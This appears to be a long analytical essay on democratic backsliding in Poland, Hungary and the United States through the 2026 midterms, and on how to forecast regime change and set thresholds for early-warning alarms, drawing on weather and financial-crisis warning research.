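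In Poland, the Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in 2015 but never had enough seats to rewrite the constitution, so it relied on ordinary laws and court appointments. In March 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against one of its laws, and the government refused to publish the ruling. That refusal was more informative than the law, because governments often lose cases in constitutional courts but rarely refuse to recognize the judgment. From then on there was strong evidence of erosion, but much less evidence of approaching breakdown, because the opposition could still win elections, as it did in 2023.

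Although Poland's rules were looser than Hungary's, they have so far been harder to undo. Polish presidents allied with Law and Justice have held a veto that the new government lacks the votes to override, and Nord and colleagues report that some of the previous government's legacy has proved hard to remove. Hungary's rules became open to change all at once, because the party that won the election also won enough seats to change them. An observer who asks who can reverse a change should therefore also ask how likely those people are to gain enough power to do so.

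### 6 January 2021

After losing the 2020 election, Trump and his allies pressed officials to "find" votes and filed dozens of lawsuits, but judges dismissed nearly all of them for lack of evidence. On 6 January 2021, thousands of his supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result. Congress finished certifying it early the next morning.

By then it was clear that the courts, state officials and Congress had done their jobs and that no rule had changed. It was also clear that a sitting president had tried to overturn an election, which is extremely rare in old democracies. The first fact showed that the checks had held this time, and the second that the risk of another attempt had risen.

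For the next three years the reassuring reading looked right. The American LDI recovered part of its earlier loss, and most of the losing candidates for Congress in 2022 conceded. Then, on his first day back in office in 2025, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack and shortened the sentences of 14 others. The legal response had seemed settled, but one person could undo most of it in a day. So an observer should ask who can reverse the response to an event, as well as who can reverse the event itself. This does not show that the attack caused the decline of 2025, since Trump returned to power by winning an election.

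### The United States from 2025 to the midterms

Some observers passed judgment on American democracy within weeks of Trump's return. *Is American democracy doomed?* quotes the Polity index's notice that the country was "no longer considered a democracy". By August 2025, with more evidence available, Carrier and Carothers (2025) found in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* that American erosion shared many features with other prominent cases but differed from them in important ways.

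The evidence from 2025 on the five questions is mixed. Trump governed largely through executive orders, 225 of them that year, which a successor can revoke. But more than 300,000 federal employees also left, and no order can bring back their experience. Congress passed only 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, and did little to check the president. Courts did more, and four federal judges ruled against orders that punished law firms for representing Trump's opponents. After the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs in early 2026, Trump imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. He complied with the ruling but got around its effect, so the episode supports both the view that the courts still constrain him and the view that they do so only weakly.

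Treisman told Gultasli that "we have to reserve judgment" on whether this was an intense challenge that democracy would survive or a longer erosion. He went further and argued that no indicator can reliably separate a lasting change from a passing one while it is happening. He is right that we can't be certain at that stage, but we can still update the odds. In Poland, the unpublished ruling of 2016 was already good evidence that the trouble wouldn't pass quickly.

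Several events before the November 2026 midterms suggested that the elections were in danger. The Justice Department demanded voter records from nearly every state and sued 24 that refused. FBI agents searched an election warehouse in Georgia. In March 2025, Trump signed an order to tighten voting rules, though judges blocked many of its provisions.

The political scientist Frances Lee made a prediction anyway. In an article that September, she wrote that she expected the vote to follow the normal pattern of American midterms, and called this "falsifiable optimism". Sides and Lee (2026), in *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, compare her predictions with the results:

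| Prediction | What had happened by 9 November |
|---|---|
| Normal midterm patterns will hold | The president's party lost seats, about as many as his approval rating implied |
| New district maps won't protect the party in power | In North Carolina, Republicans drew a map to win 11 of 14 seats, and Democrats looked set to hold 10 |
| Losers will mostly accept defeat | Losing candidates conceded, and Trump accepted the overall result |

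Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterms. *The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy, 2026) puts turnout at about 49%, which is very high for a midterm. Lee's forecast deserves more weight than explanations written afterwards, because she published it before the outcome was known.

The defeat of the president's party is the weakest part of this evidence. That party has lost seats in about nine of every ten midterms since 1938. If tampering had cut the chance of a loss to 50% (an invented figure), a loss would lower the probability of tampering only from a starting estimate of 50% to about 35%. Governments that have eroded democracy can also lose elections, as Hungary and Poland show. The concessions are stronger evidence because Trump's acceptance was much less predictable. He had refused to accept defeat in 2020 and had signalled that he might call these results rigged.

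Commentators agreed on the result of the midterms but not on what it meant. Political scientists interviewed in Langfitt's (2026) *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* were encouraged. McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, wrote that Trump's autocratic project was winding down and that any further attempts to undermine democratic institutions would fail. Grossman (2026), in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*, published the same day, expected the backsliding to continue and probably get worse. Bacon (2026), in *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn’t*, argued that the Democrats had won despite antidemocratic barriers that remain in place.

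McFaul is more certain about the next two years than the evidence justifies. The midterms are strong evidence that American elections still worked in 2026, but weak evidence about the press, the civil service or the president's respect for court orders, which voters didn't directly change. Trump keeps his veto and his control of the executive branch until January 2029.

The outlook for Congress is better. Its oversight collapsed in 2025 because the majority chose not to use powers it still had, and a new majority can use them at once. Any revival would take time to appear in the data, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027 and V-Dem's scores for that year should come out in March 2028.

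## How well regime change has been forecast

Frances Lee's prediction about the 2026 midterms was easy to check because she published it before the vote. Other forecasters have published probabilities of war, regime change and attacks on institutions, some for nearly every country. Their records show how much warning anyone has managed to give, but they are easy to misread because these events are rare.

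### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. If 4% of countries become less democratic in a typical period, a forecaster who gives every country a 4% chance is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which countries to watch.

The Brier score, also called the mean squared error, takes into account how well a forecaster tells the cases apart:

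Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, a common benchmark for a forecaster with no information.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 countries have a transition (a move to a less democratic type of regime). Suppose also that a model gives 100 of the countries a 25% chance each, and 25 of them have a transition. It gives the other 900 a chance of about 1.7% each, and 15 of them have a transition.

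| Forecaster | Yes-or-no calls that are right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Says 0% for every country | 96% | 0.040 |
| Says 4% for every country, and so never warns | 96% | 0.038 |
| Model, warning about its 100 riskiest countries | 91% | 0.034 |

The model predicts most of the transitions, but it is less accurate overall than always predicting no transition, because 75 of its 100 warnings are false. It has the best Brier score, but only by a narrow margin. All three Brier scores are much better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so the fair comparison for a rare event is with always forecasting the base rate.

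### The Political Instability Task Force model

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model built for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group with CIA funding. The model forecasts civil wars, mass killings by the state, and "adverse regime changes" two years ahead. Most of the regime changes are falls of at least six points on the 21-point Polity scale within three years, so a country losing one point a year would never count.

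The team took 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 and matched each with three stable countries from the same region and year. Four facts were enough to separate the two groups with over 80% accuracy:

- the type of regime
- the infant mortality rate
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated against a minority

Regime type was the strongest predictor of instability. In partial democracies where politics had become a fight between uncompromising blocs, the odds of instability were about 37 times those in full autocracies. Adding income, ethnic diversity or oil exports did not usefully improve the forecasts, and neural networks did not do substantially better than the simple model.

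The researchers then imagined an analyst who used the model each year from 1995 to 2004 to warn about the riskiest fifth of countries. They estimated the model's weights only from earlier years.

| | Instability two years later | No instability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 18 | 233 |
| **No warning** | 3 | 992 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but 93% of its warnings were not followed by an outbreak in the forecast year. It was right 81% of the time, while always predicting no outbreak would have been right 98% of the time. The model was still useful because the chance of instability was 7.2% when it gave a warning and 0.3% when it didn't, compared with about 1.7% overall. An analyst using it would have had about 25 countries to watch each year, about two of which were heading for instability.

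Some of the 233 false alarms were probably early rather than wrong, because the test counted a warning as false even if war began one year later than forecast. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries entering the top tenth for risk have an outbreak within five years. That is probably too high for a live system, because the estimate comes from the matched samples, where outbreaks are far more common than in the world as a whole.

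In the matched samples, 87% of the cases the model ranked in the top tenth for risk had an outbreak two years later. In the test on all countries, 14 of roughly 125 did, or 11%. The model was much the same in both, but the matched samples were designed so that a quarter of cases had outbreaks, compared with fewer than one in fifty worldwide.

Of the three outbreaks without a warning, one came from the second-riskiest fifth of the ranking and two from the third. None came from the safest two fifths, so the model was good at identifying where outbreaks would not happen. An operator could have covered every outbreak by widening the warning list, but the list would then have included about three fifths of the world.

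This record is weaker evidence about democracy than it may seem, because only nine of the 21 outbreaks were regime changes without a war or mass killing. The test was also easier than a real forecast, since the team had chosen the four inputs using data that already included 17 of the 21 outbreaks.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, retested the model over a longer period. Its predictive power varied greatly over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, which amounts to a structural break in the relationship the model relies on.

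Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, concludes from similar problems in economics that forecasters should judge a model's accuracy period by period instead of by one average. A warning system that reports only its lifetime accuracy could fail for years before that average drops noticeably.

### V-Dem's forecasts

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced a V-Dem project that forecasts adverse regime transitions within two years for 169 countries. An adverse transition is any move down V-Dem's four regime types, which run from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. The United States' change to an electoral democracy in 2025 would count, although it would not meet the Task Force's definition of an adverse regime change.

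V-Dem's *V-Forecast* describes a method that takes the simple average of forecasts from three machine learning models. The models use more than 400 variables, including V-Dem's own scores, population, coups and armed conflicts. To test the method, the team trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009, forecast the next two years from the 2010 data, then added a year and repeated the process.

For its test forecasts from 2010 to 2019, the team reports an 85% chance that the models ranked a random country with a transition above a random country without one, against 50% for guessing. It also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events better. For each country that had a transition, this method finds what share of the countries ranked at least as high had one, and the score is roughly the average of those shares. The models scored 0.45, against 0.04 for forecasts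 that use only the base rate.

V-Dem's summary doesn't count false alarms or misses, but a score of 0.45 implies, very roughly, a little over one false alarm per hit, averaged over the list. The Task Force model had 13 per hit. The comparison isn't fair, because transitions are more than twice as common as the Task Force's outbreaks and the analyst's list covered a fifth of the world.

A live system would probably do worse, for two reasons. The test used version 12 of V-Dem's data throughout, so the models had later revisions that a live system would lack. Transitions are also defined by fixed cutoffs between regime types. A country near a cutoff is easy to flag and likely to cross it, sometimes because of measurement error alone, so part of the models' score may come from predicting noise.

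A related project, the Democratic Space Barometer, doesn't use those fixed thresholds. According to V-Dem, it forecasts large yearly changes in six areas, such as elections, information and freedom of association, with separate models for improvements and declines in each. This would suit a warning system better, because steady scores in other areas wouldn't mask a collapse in one.

The more recent *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, by Djuve, presents models that forecast breakdown in general, and four types of it, each month. A "breakdown" here can end any kind of regime, not only a democracy. Monthly forecasts could shorten the delay, but they make accuracy an even more misleading measure. If 4% of countries have an event over two years, only about 0.17% have one in a given month, so always predicting "no" is right 99.8% of the time.

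### Expert forecasts

Experts' forecasts can be checked against events, but nobody can prove that their ratings of American democracy are too gloomy, because nobody knows its true level. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little, who also co-wrote the article that questioned V-Dem's raters, worked with Bright Line Watch to check forecasts by the political scientists it surveyed. They looked at 69 possible events that were clearly bad for democracy, each with about 250 forecasts. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% happened.

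| Probability an expert gave | How often the event happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10% (average 5%) | 3% |
| 40–50% | Less than 25% |
| Over 90% | 61% |

The outcomes aren't independent, which weakens the evidence somewhat. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the experts expected 44% of the events to occur and 11% did. They thought it very likely that Donald Trump would attack the counting of late mail votes and that he would encourage violence during the voting or counting. He had much less reason to do either once he was winning, so one election result probably settled several questions. But the experts were too pessimistic in all four surveys, and Little doubts that chance explains this.

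The Brier scores show what could be salvaged.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

Little's benchmark of 0.25 for these scores is too easy to beat. Someone who gave every event 22% would have scored 0.17, better than the typical expert and level with the median, though nobody knew the 22% figure beforehand. The corrected scores also benefit from hindsight, because Little fitted the correction to the events he then scored. It would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

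The experts were much better at ranking the events by likelihood than at assigning them probabilities. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, one happened (the indictment of Hunter Biden by the end of 2023). Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. An operator who surveys experts should therefore take near-certain forecasts seriously and heavily discount those in the middle of the range. Little's correction lowers a median of 70% to 41% and a median of 50% to 14%.

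Across all the surveys, the experts rated American democracy 65 out of 100 on average, while those whose forecasts were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic rated it 70. This gap of about five points may reflect the effect of experts' mood on their scores. Little can't test whether the gap has grown, because the questions changed from survey to survey.

Specialists in American politics made the best forecasts, but they too overstated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. Knowing a field doesn't generally make people good forecasters. UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in 2020 and 2021 in which social scientists, on average, did no better than simple statistical methods such as extending historical averages.

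### Crowds, markets and AI forecasters

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where anyone can enter a probability, and the site combines the entries without any betting. Its Democracy Threat Index averages the forecasts for a set of events that Bright Line Watch selected. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025 and 2026 had happened by July 2026.

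The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the index's forecast for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%. Its writer considers the index more transparent than expert ratings but doubts its figures for earlier years. The organisers wrote the questions in 2025, then counted how many of the events had happened in 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. Someone looking for new threats in 2025 will naturally choose events that had seldom happened before, which makes the past look safer. For example, one question about bribery mentions cryptocurrency payments, a form that the writer so far associates with Republicans.

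An average also gives mild and severe events equal weight, so eleven relatively minor abuses would move the index as much as eleven that included a cancelled election.

Real-money markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi should be harder to manipulate, because others can profit by correcting a price that someone has pushed too far. The post suggests copying some of the questions to these markets as a safeguard.

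AI systems now forecast these events too. Before the midterms, Metaculus users thought it unlikely that two or more losers of competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede, and so did the experts once their forecasts were corrected for pessimism. The AI forecasters thought it more likely. Sides and Lee reported on 9 November that losing candidates had conceded, so the humans appear to have been right, but one question isn't enough to show which group forecasts better.

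### How the wording decides the answer

A forecast is only as clear as the event it describes. Three questions about the United States in 2026 could all pass for the same worry:

| Question | Who settles it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a constitutional crisis? | Whoever judges the question | No agreed threshold |
| Will V-Dem class the country as an autocracy? | V-Dem, in March 2027 | Depends on its experts and formula |
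| Will the Supreme Court let presidents fire the heads of independent agencies? | The court's ruling | May say little about erosion |

Some people would call Trump's new tariff after the Supreme Court's ruling a constitutional crisis, and others would call it ordinary politics. Two forecasters who both correctly expected that response could therefore have put the probability of a constitutional crisis at 80% and 10%.

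A V-Dem category removes that ambiguity but brings in V-Dem's definitions. *26 things we think will happen in 2026*, by Vox, includes the question of whether the United States will remain an electoral democracy. On V-Dem's scale the answer is very probably yes, since the American EDI for 2025 was 0.74 and the threshold for an electoral democracy is around 0.5. But when Bright Line Watch offered its experts four descriptions of the American system in July 2026, 41% chose the one with "unfair, tilted elections" and weak checks on power, while 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks. A forecaster therefore has to know whose definition will settle the question.

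Forecasts of a named court ruling are the easiest to settle. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court removed the job protections of agency heads. At least three in four of the experts called that decision a threat to democracy, but a correct forecast of the ruling wouldn't have shown whether they were right.

A question that asks whether something will happen at least once can have a high probability even if the event is rare. One question in the November 2024 survey asked whether Trump's appointees would challenge the broadcast licence of "one or more" media outlets. If there were 100 broadcasters, each with an independent 2% chance of a challenge, the chance of at least one challenge would be 87%.

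Some forecasting questions are resolved by expert opinion. Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025) is about the experts' rating at the end of each year. In July 2026 the experts' rating was 60. Human forecasters expected it to fall to 51 by the end of the year, and two AI forecasters expected 56. These are forecasts of what political scientists will think, so they can't be an independent check on the ratings.

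### Whether scholars should have seen the decline coming

Critics have compared political scientists to the experts on the Soviet Union who did not foresee its collapse. In *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), Sheri Berman, a political scientist at Barnard College, accepts part of the criticism but argues that democracy's decline was predictable, even if few people predicted it.

Waves of new democracies followed the revolutions of 1848 and both world wars, and each time many of them soon failed, because toppling a dictator is easier than building lasting institutions. Another round of failures was therefore likely after the record number of transitions in the late 20th century.

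The other part concerns old, rich democracies, where the historical pattern gives no reason to expect trouble. Berman draws on scholars who studied the collapse of democracy in Germany between the wars and argued that wealth protects democracy only when it brings a large middle class, social mobility, and divisions that cut across one another, so that people who disagree about religion may still vote together. The United States has grown more unequal, and its party, educational and regional divisions increasingly coincide. But scholars still trusted its wealth and long-standing institutions to protect its democracy, and one prominent scholar put the chance of collapse at "practically zero".

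The historical part holds up better. The recent record broadly supports its general prediction about new democracies, although it isn't specific about which would fail or when. The argument that the decline in the United States was predictable is weaker. Berman chose the theory after seeing the decline, and she doesn't compare the rich democracies that became more unequal and divided with those that didn't. Inequality and polarization also rose for decades, so the theory would have justified a warning in 1995 as easily as in 2015.

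The Task Force model gives some independent support to her mechanism, since hardened factions were its strongest danger sign. But that sign applied to partial democracies, and Goldstone and colleagues counted every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, as a full democracy, with a much lower risk.

The estimate of "practically zero" hasn't been proved wrong either. Like Treisman's very low estimates for breakdown, it was for the risk of collapse, not of a steep decline short of it.

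The political scientists in Bright Line Watch's surveys expected about twice as many bad events as occurred, so as a group they were not too complacent. A reader in 2024 could have found estimates of American collapse that were close to zero and forecasts of individual abuses that were far too high, but hardly any probability for the decline that V-Dem later recorded.

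## Choosing the threshold for an alarm

Whether to act on a forecast probability of 20% depends on how burdensome the action is and how much harm it would prevent. Designers of an alarm for institutional erosion can borrow from meteorologists, who have studied this choice for about a century, and from economists, who have studied it for financial crises since the 1990s.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a preventive step costs *C*, that the harm would cost *L*, and that the step would prevent all of it. If the probability of the harm is *p*, someone who acts pays *C* whatever happens, and someone who doesn't act pays *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

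*p* > *C* / *L*

A hypothetical foundation could spend $2 million on legal help for threatened judges to prevent harm it values at $20 million. It should spend the money once the probability of the harm passes 10%. Most of the time the harm wouldn't have happened anyway, but the grants that do prevent it save enough to cover the wasted ones.

Real thresholds are often that low. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, Richardson collects estimates of *C*/*L* of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and about 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

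The rule rests on four assumptions, and Richardson shows what happens when each one fails.

- **The step prevents all the harm.** If it prevents only part, the cost has to be divided by the preventable part. If legal help would avert only half of the $20 million, the foundation's threshold rises to 20%.
- **Costs and losses share a scale.** Nobody can put a price on an independent court, but a price isn't necessary. The user can imagine choosing between the certain cost of acting and a gamble on the harm, and ask what probability of harm would make the two equally bad. That probability is the threshold.
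- **Only the average matters.** People who dread one enormous loss will want to act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*.
- **The probabilities are calibrated.** Little's correction for experts' pessimism, for example, turned a forecast of 70% into 41%, so a user with a threshold of 50% would have acted on the raw forecast but not on the corrected one.

### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *H* (the share of real cases that trigger an alarm) and the false positive rate *F* (the share of quiet cases that trigger one):

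share of true alarms = *bH* / [*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

At a base rate of about 2% for new episodes of erosion, 1,000 country-years contain about 20 real cases. An alarm with 80% detection and 5% false positives catches 16 of them and also sounds in 49 of the 980 quiet country-years, so about one alarm in four is right. With 50% detection and 1% false positives, it catches 10 and sounds falsely about 10 times, so about one in two is right. The second setting gives fewer false alarms but misses ten real cases instead of four.

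Both settings could belong to the same system with two different thresholds. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, an alarm that never sounds is at the bottom left corner and one that always sounds is at the top right. Alarms that sound at random fall on the diagonal between them. A useful system traces a curve above the diagonal as its threshold is loosened. The curve climbs steeply at first, because a strict threshold catches the most obvious cases with few false alarms, and then flattens as the remaining cases become harder to tell from noise.

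The table follows such a curve through three thresholds. The loose one is also invented.

| Threshold | False positives | Detection | Alarms per 1,000 country-years | True share of all alarms | True share of the added alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 50% | 20 | 51% | 51% |
| Middle | 5% | 80% | 65 | 25% | 13% |
| Loose | 20% | 95% | 215 | 9% | 2% |

The last column should guide the choice. Moving from the middle to the loose threshold adds 150 alarms, of which three are true. That is worthwhile only for someone who would act on a 2% chance. In general, a designer should keep loosening the threshold as long as the share of added alarms that are true is at least *C*/*L*.

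The next table gives the total cost over 1,000 country-years of acting on every alarm, counting each unprevented case of erosion as 1.

| Cost of acting (*C*/*L*) | Never act | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10.2 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 20 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| 30% | 20 | 15.9 | 23.5 | 65.5 |

Each row has a different best threshold, and a badly chosen one can be worse than having no alarm. Richardson found the same with real forecasts. A yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a ratio near 0.3 about 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but it was useless to those below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose their own threshold. An operator who publishes only "alarm" or "no alarm" sets one threshold for all users, and so in effect guesses their costs.

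### How financial warning systems set thresholds

The best-known method for currency crises comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*. Their system follows a set of monthly economic indicators. When one crosses its threshold, the system signals that a crisis may come within the next 24 months. Each indicator has its own threshold, which minimises the noise-to-signal ratio:

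noise-to-signal ratio = false positive rate / detection rate

The noise-to-signal ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The strict alarm above has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.02, so it is 50 times more likely to go off when erosion is beginning than when it isn't.

The ratio is a good measure of how much a signal should change someone's mind, but a poor way to choose a threshold, because it ignores the base rate and the harm from a missed crisis. A very strict threshold that caught only one crisis in ten, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would have a ratio of 0.01, which is better than the ratios of all three alarms in the table.

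Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, brought the policymaker's preferences into the calculation. They studied booms in asset prices in 18 mostly rich countries and ranked the indicators with a loss function:

loss = *θ* × miss rate + (1 − *θ*) × false positive rate

Here *θ* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the policymaker puts on missing a crisis. Without an indicator, the policymaker can sound the alarm all the time, for a loss of 1 − *θ*, or never sound it, for a loss of *θ*. An indicator's "usefulness" is how far its loss falls below the smaller of these two.

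| Threshold | Noise-to-signal ratio | Usefulness if *θ* = 0.5 | Usefulness if *θ* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Loose | 0.21 | 0.38 | −0.02 |

Setting *θ* at 0.5 gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight. With a 2% base rate, there are 49 quiet cases for every real one, so this setting treats one miss as being as bad as 49 false alarms. A policymaker who would act at a probability of 10% thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a *θ* of about 0.16. With that weight, the loose threshold is worse than having no alarm. Anyone who adopts this method for rare events should work out *θ* from the cost-loss ratio instead of choosing a round number.

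These systems have a mixed record on later crises. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison extended the Kaminsky system and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, these included many false alarms and an inability to predict when a crisis would come. The same paper reports that Berg and Pattillo found the system better than guessing and nearly as good as a standard statistical model.

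Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian crises of 1997, like earlier ones, struck economies already in distress. Some people had claimed that nobody could have forecast the Asian crises because they were of a new kind. Kaminsky had the benefit of hindsight, but the finding suggests that an erosion alarm might identify fragile countries without predicting the year the trouble would start.

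### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In the cost-loss rule, *C* is the only harm from a false alarm. If each false alarm also makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm, the total harm is greater than *C*.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates when the boy in Aesop's fable should raise the alarm. Answering his cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $60 in total, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his cries might be false and the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three.

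Roulston and Smith then assume that a larger share of people respond when the warning threshold *t* is higher. In their simplest version, that share equals *t*, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and acting costs almost nothing. The harm that warnings prevent is proportional to *t*(1 − *t*²), which is largest when *t* is about 58%. The British Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, far above the threshold a plain cost-loss calculation would give.

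This doesn't justify a high threshold for every alarm. Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Such an audience responds only to near-certain forecasts, which the forecaster can seldom make. Erosion alarms may well face these conditions.

Much of the evidence on whether people really behave like the villagers comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on telephone interviews with 804 people, conducted within a month of 17 severe weather events. Where a county's share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering were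 about 39% lower. Earlier work by Simmons and Sutter found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where an area's share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. A county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people there had acted on a warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow later warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

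Neither survey settles the matter. Only 11% of the people Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part, and they urge caution about the result. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, about 87% of warnings were false in the average county, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false. With so few counties where warnings were usually right, an effect would have been hard to detect. Both teams found that people don't know how often their local warnings are false, so any effect probably works more through experience or trust than through a conscious count.

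An experiment avoids the differences between counties. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, paid 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to play a game of ten seasons. Each season, they saw a forecast and said how much of a 500-point budget they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some people received accurate forecasts, some received forecasts prone to false alarms, and others received forecasts prone to misses. The table shows the average offers in the last season, when everyone received accurate forecasts.

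| Earlier forecasts | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 349 | 202 |

The cry-wolf effect is real but small, a fall of about 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation, even though more than half of the warnings this group received were false. The probability stated in the forecast mattered much more than the history of errors. The game lasted about ten minutes and players could lose at most £5, so the effect could be larger or smaller when the stakes are real.

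Frequent alarms may weaken people's response more than false ones do. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. The response weakened between March and September 2022, and by just as much where few recent alerts had been false. It weakened most among people who had spent the longest time under alert. On days when the government also issued a special nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, the response was about 50% stronger. People could therefore stop responding to an alarm that stays on for years, as a list of declining countries tends to, even if every entry is correct.

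These studies all concern members of the public who must decide within minutes or a few days. An erosion alarm would mostly go to officials, funders and journalists, who have time to read the evidence but may also remember an embarrassing mistake for longer.

### Warnings that work

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Suppose a system issues 40 warnings, 20 of them concern real threats, and the response stops half of those threats. Harm will follow only 10 of the 40 warnings, so the system will seem to have been right 25% of the time when it was right 50% of the time. If the response stopped every threat, even a system that detected all of them would seem never to have been right. An operator who raised the threshold because the system seemed inaccurate would lose warnings of real threats.

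Protest, litigation and pressure from abroad can stop an attack on a court, so a correct alarm can look false if it prompts them. Tornado forecasters don't have this problem, because sheltering doesn't stop a tornado.

It is just as easy to count a false alarm as a success, because any operator can claim that the alarm averted the event and nobody can prove otherwise.

One option is to estimate what would have happened without the response. Van Dijcke and colleagues measured how strongly people's movement after an alert was associated with fewer casualties, then calculated how many casualties there would have been if nobody had moved. They estimate that the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 casualties, or 35% to 45% of the number recorded. They had data on thousands of alerts, whereas an erosion alarm might sound a few times a year.

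Counting attempts is more practical than counting only successes. Of the 60 attempts to evade term limits that Little and Meng counted, 26 failed. An evaluator who counts only successes would score a correct warning about any of those 26 as a false alarm. South Korea's martial law also failed, but the decree proved that the threat was real. The operator should therefore decide in advance what evidence of an attempt, such as a draft law or an order to the police, will make a warning count as correct even if the attempt fails.

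Forecasters can also publish two probabilities, one for the case where nobody responds and one for the case where a named response goes ahead. They can then compare the outcome with the forecast that matches what people did, which keeps the operator from claiming credit for every quiet year.

### Graded alarms

Responses to an alarm differ enormously in the resources they take and the harm they risk, so one system needs several thresholds. Asking an analyst to spend a week on a country takes few resources, but cutting off aid to its government is a drastic step that may hurt the wrong people. The analyst's review makes sense even at a low probability of a structural break, and its main benefit is information that helps decide whether and how to cut aid.

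The invented alarms from earlier show how much this can save. Suppose the costly action has a *C*/*L* of 10% and an investigation costs a tenth as much. The investigators confirm 90% of real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. As before, the total is over 1,000 country-years and counts each unprevented case of erosion as 1.

| Design | Costly actions taken | Share that are right | Total cost |
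|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm at the middle threshold | 65 | 25% | 10.5 |
| Investigate every alarm at the loose threshold, act if confirmed | 27 | 64% | 7.7 |
| The same, but investigators wrongly confirm 50% of false alarms | 115 | 15% | 16.6 |

The two-stage design catches 17 real cases, compared with 16 for the single alarm, and leads to fewer than half as many costly actions. The loose threshold was worse than no alarm when every alarm led to action, but it is the best starting point for the two-stage design.

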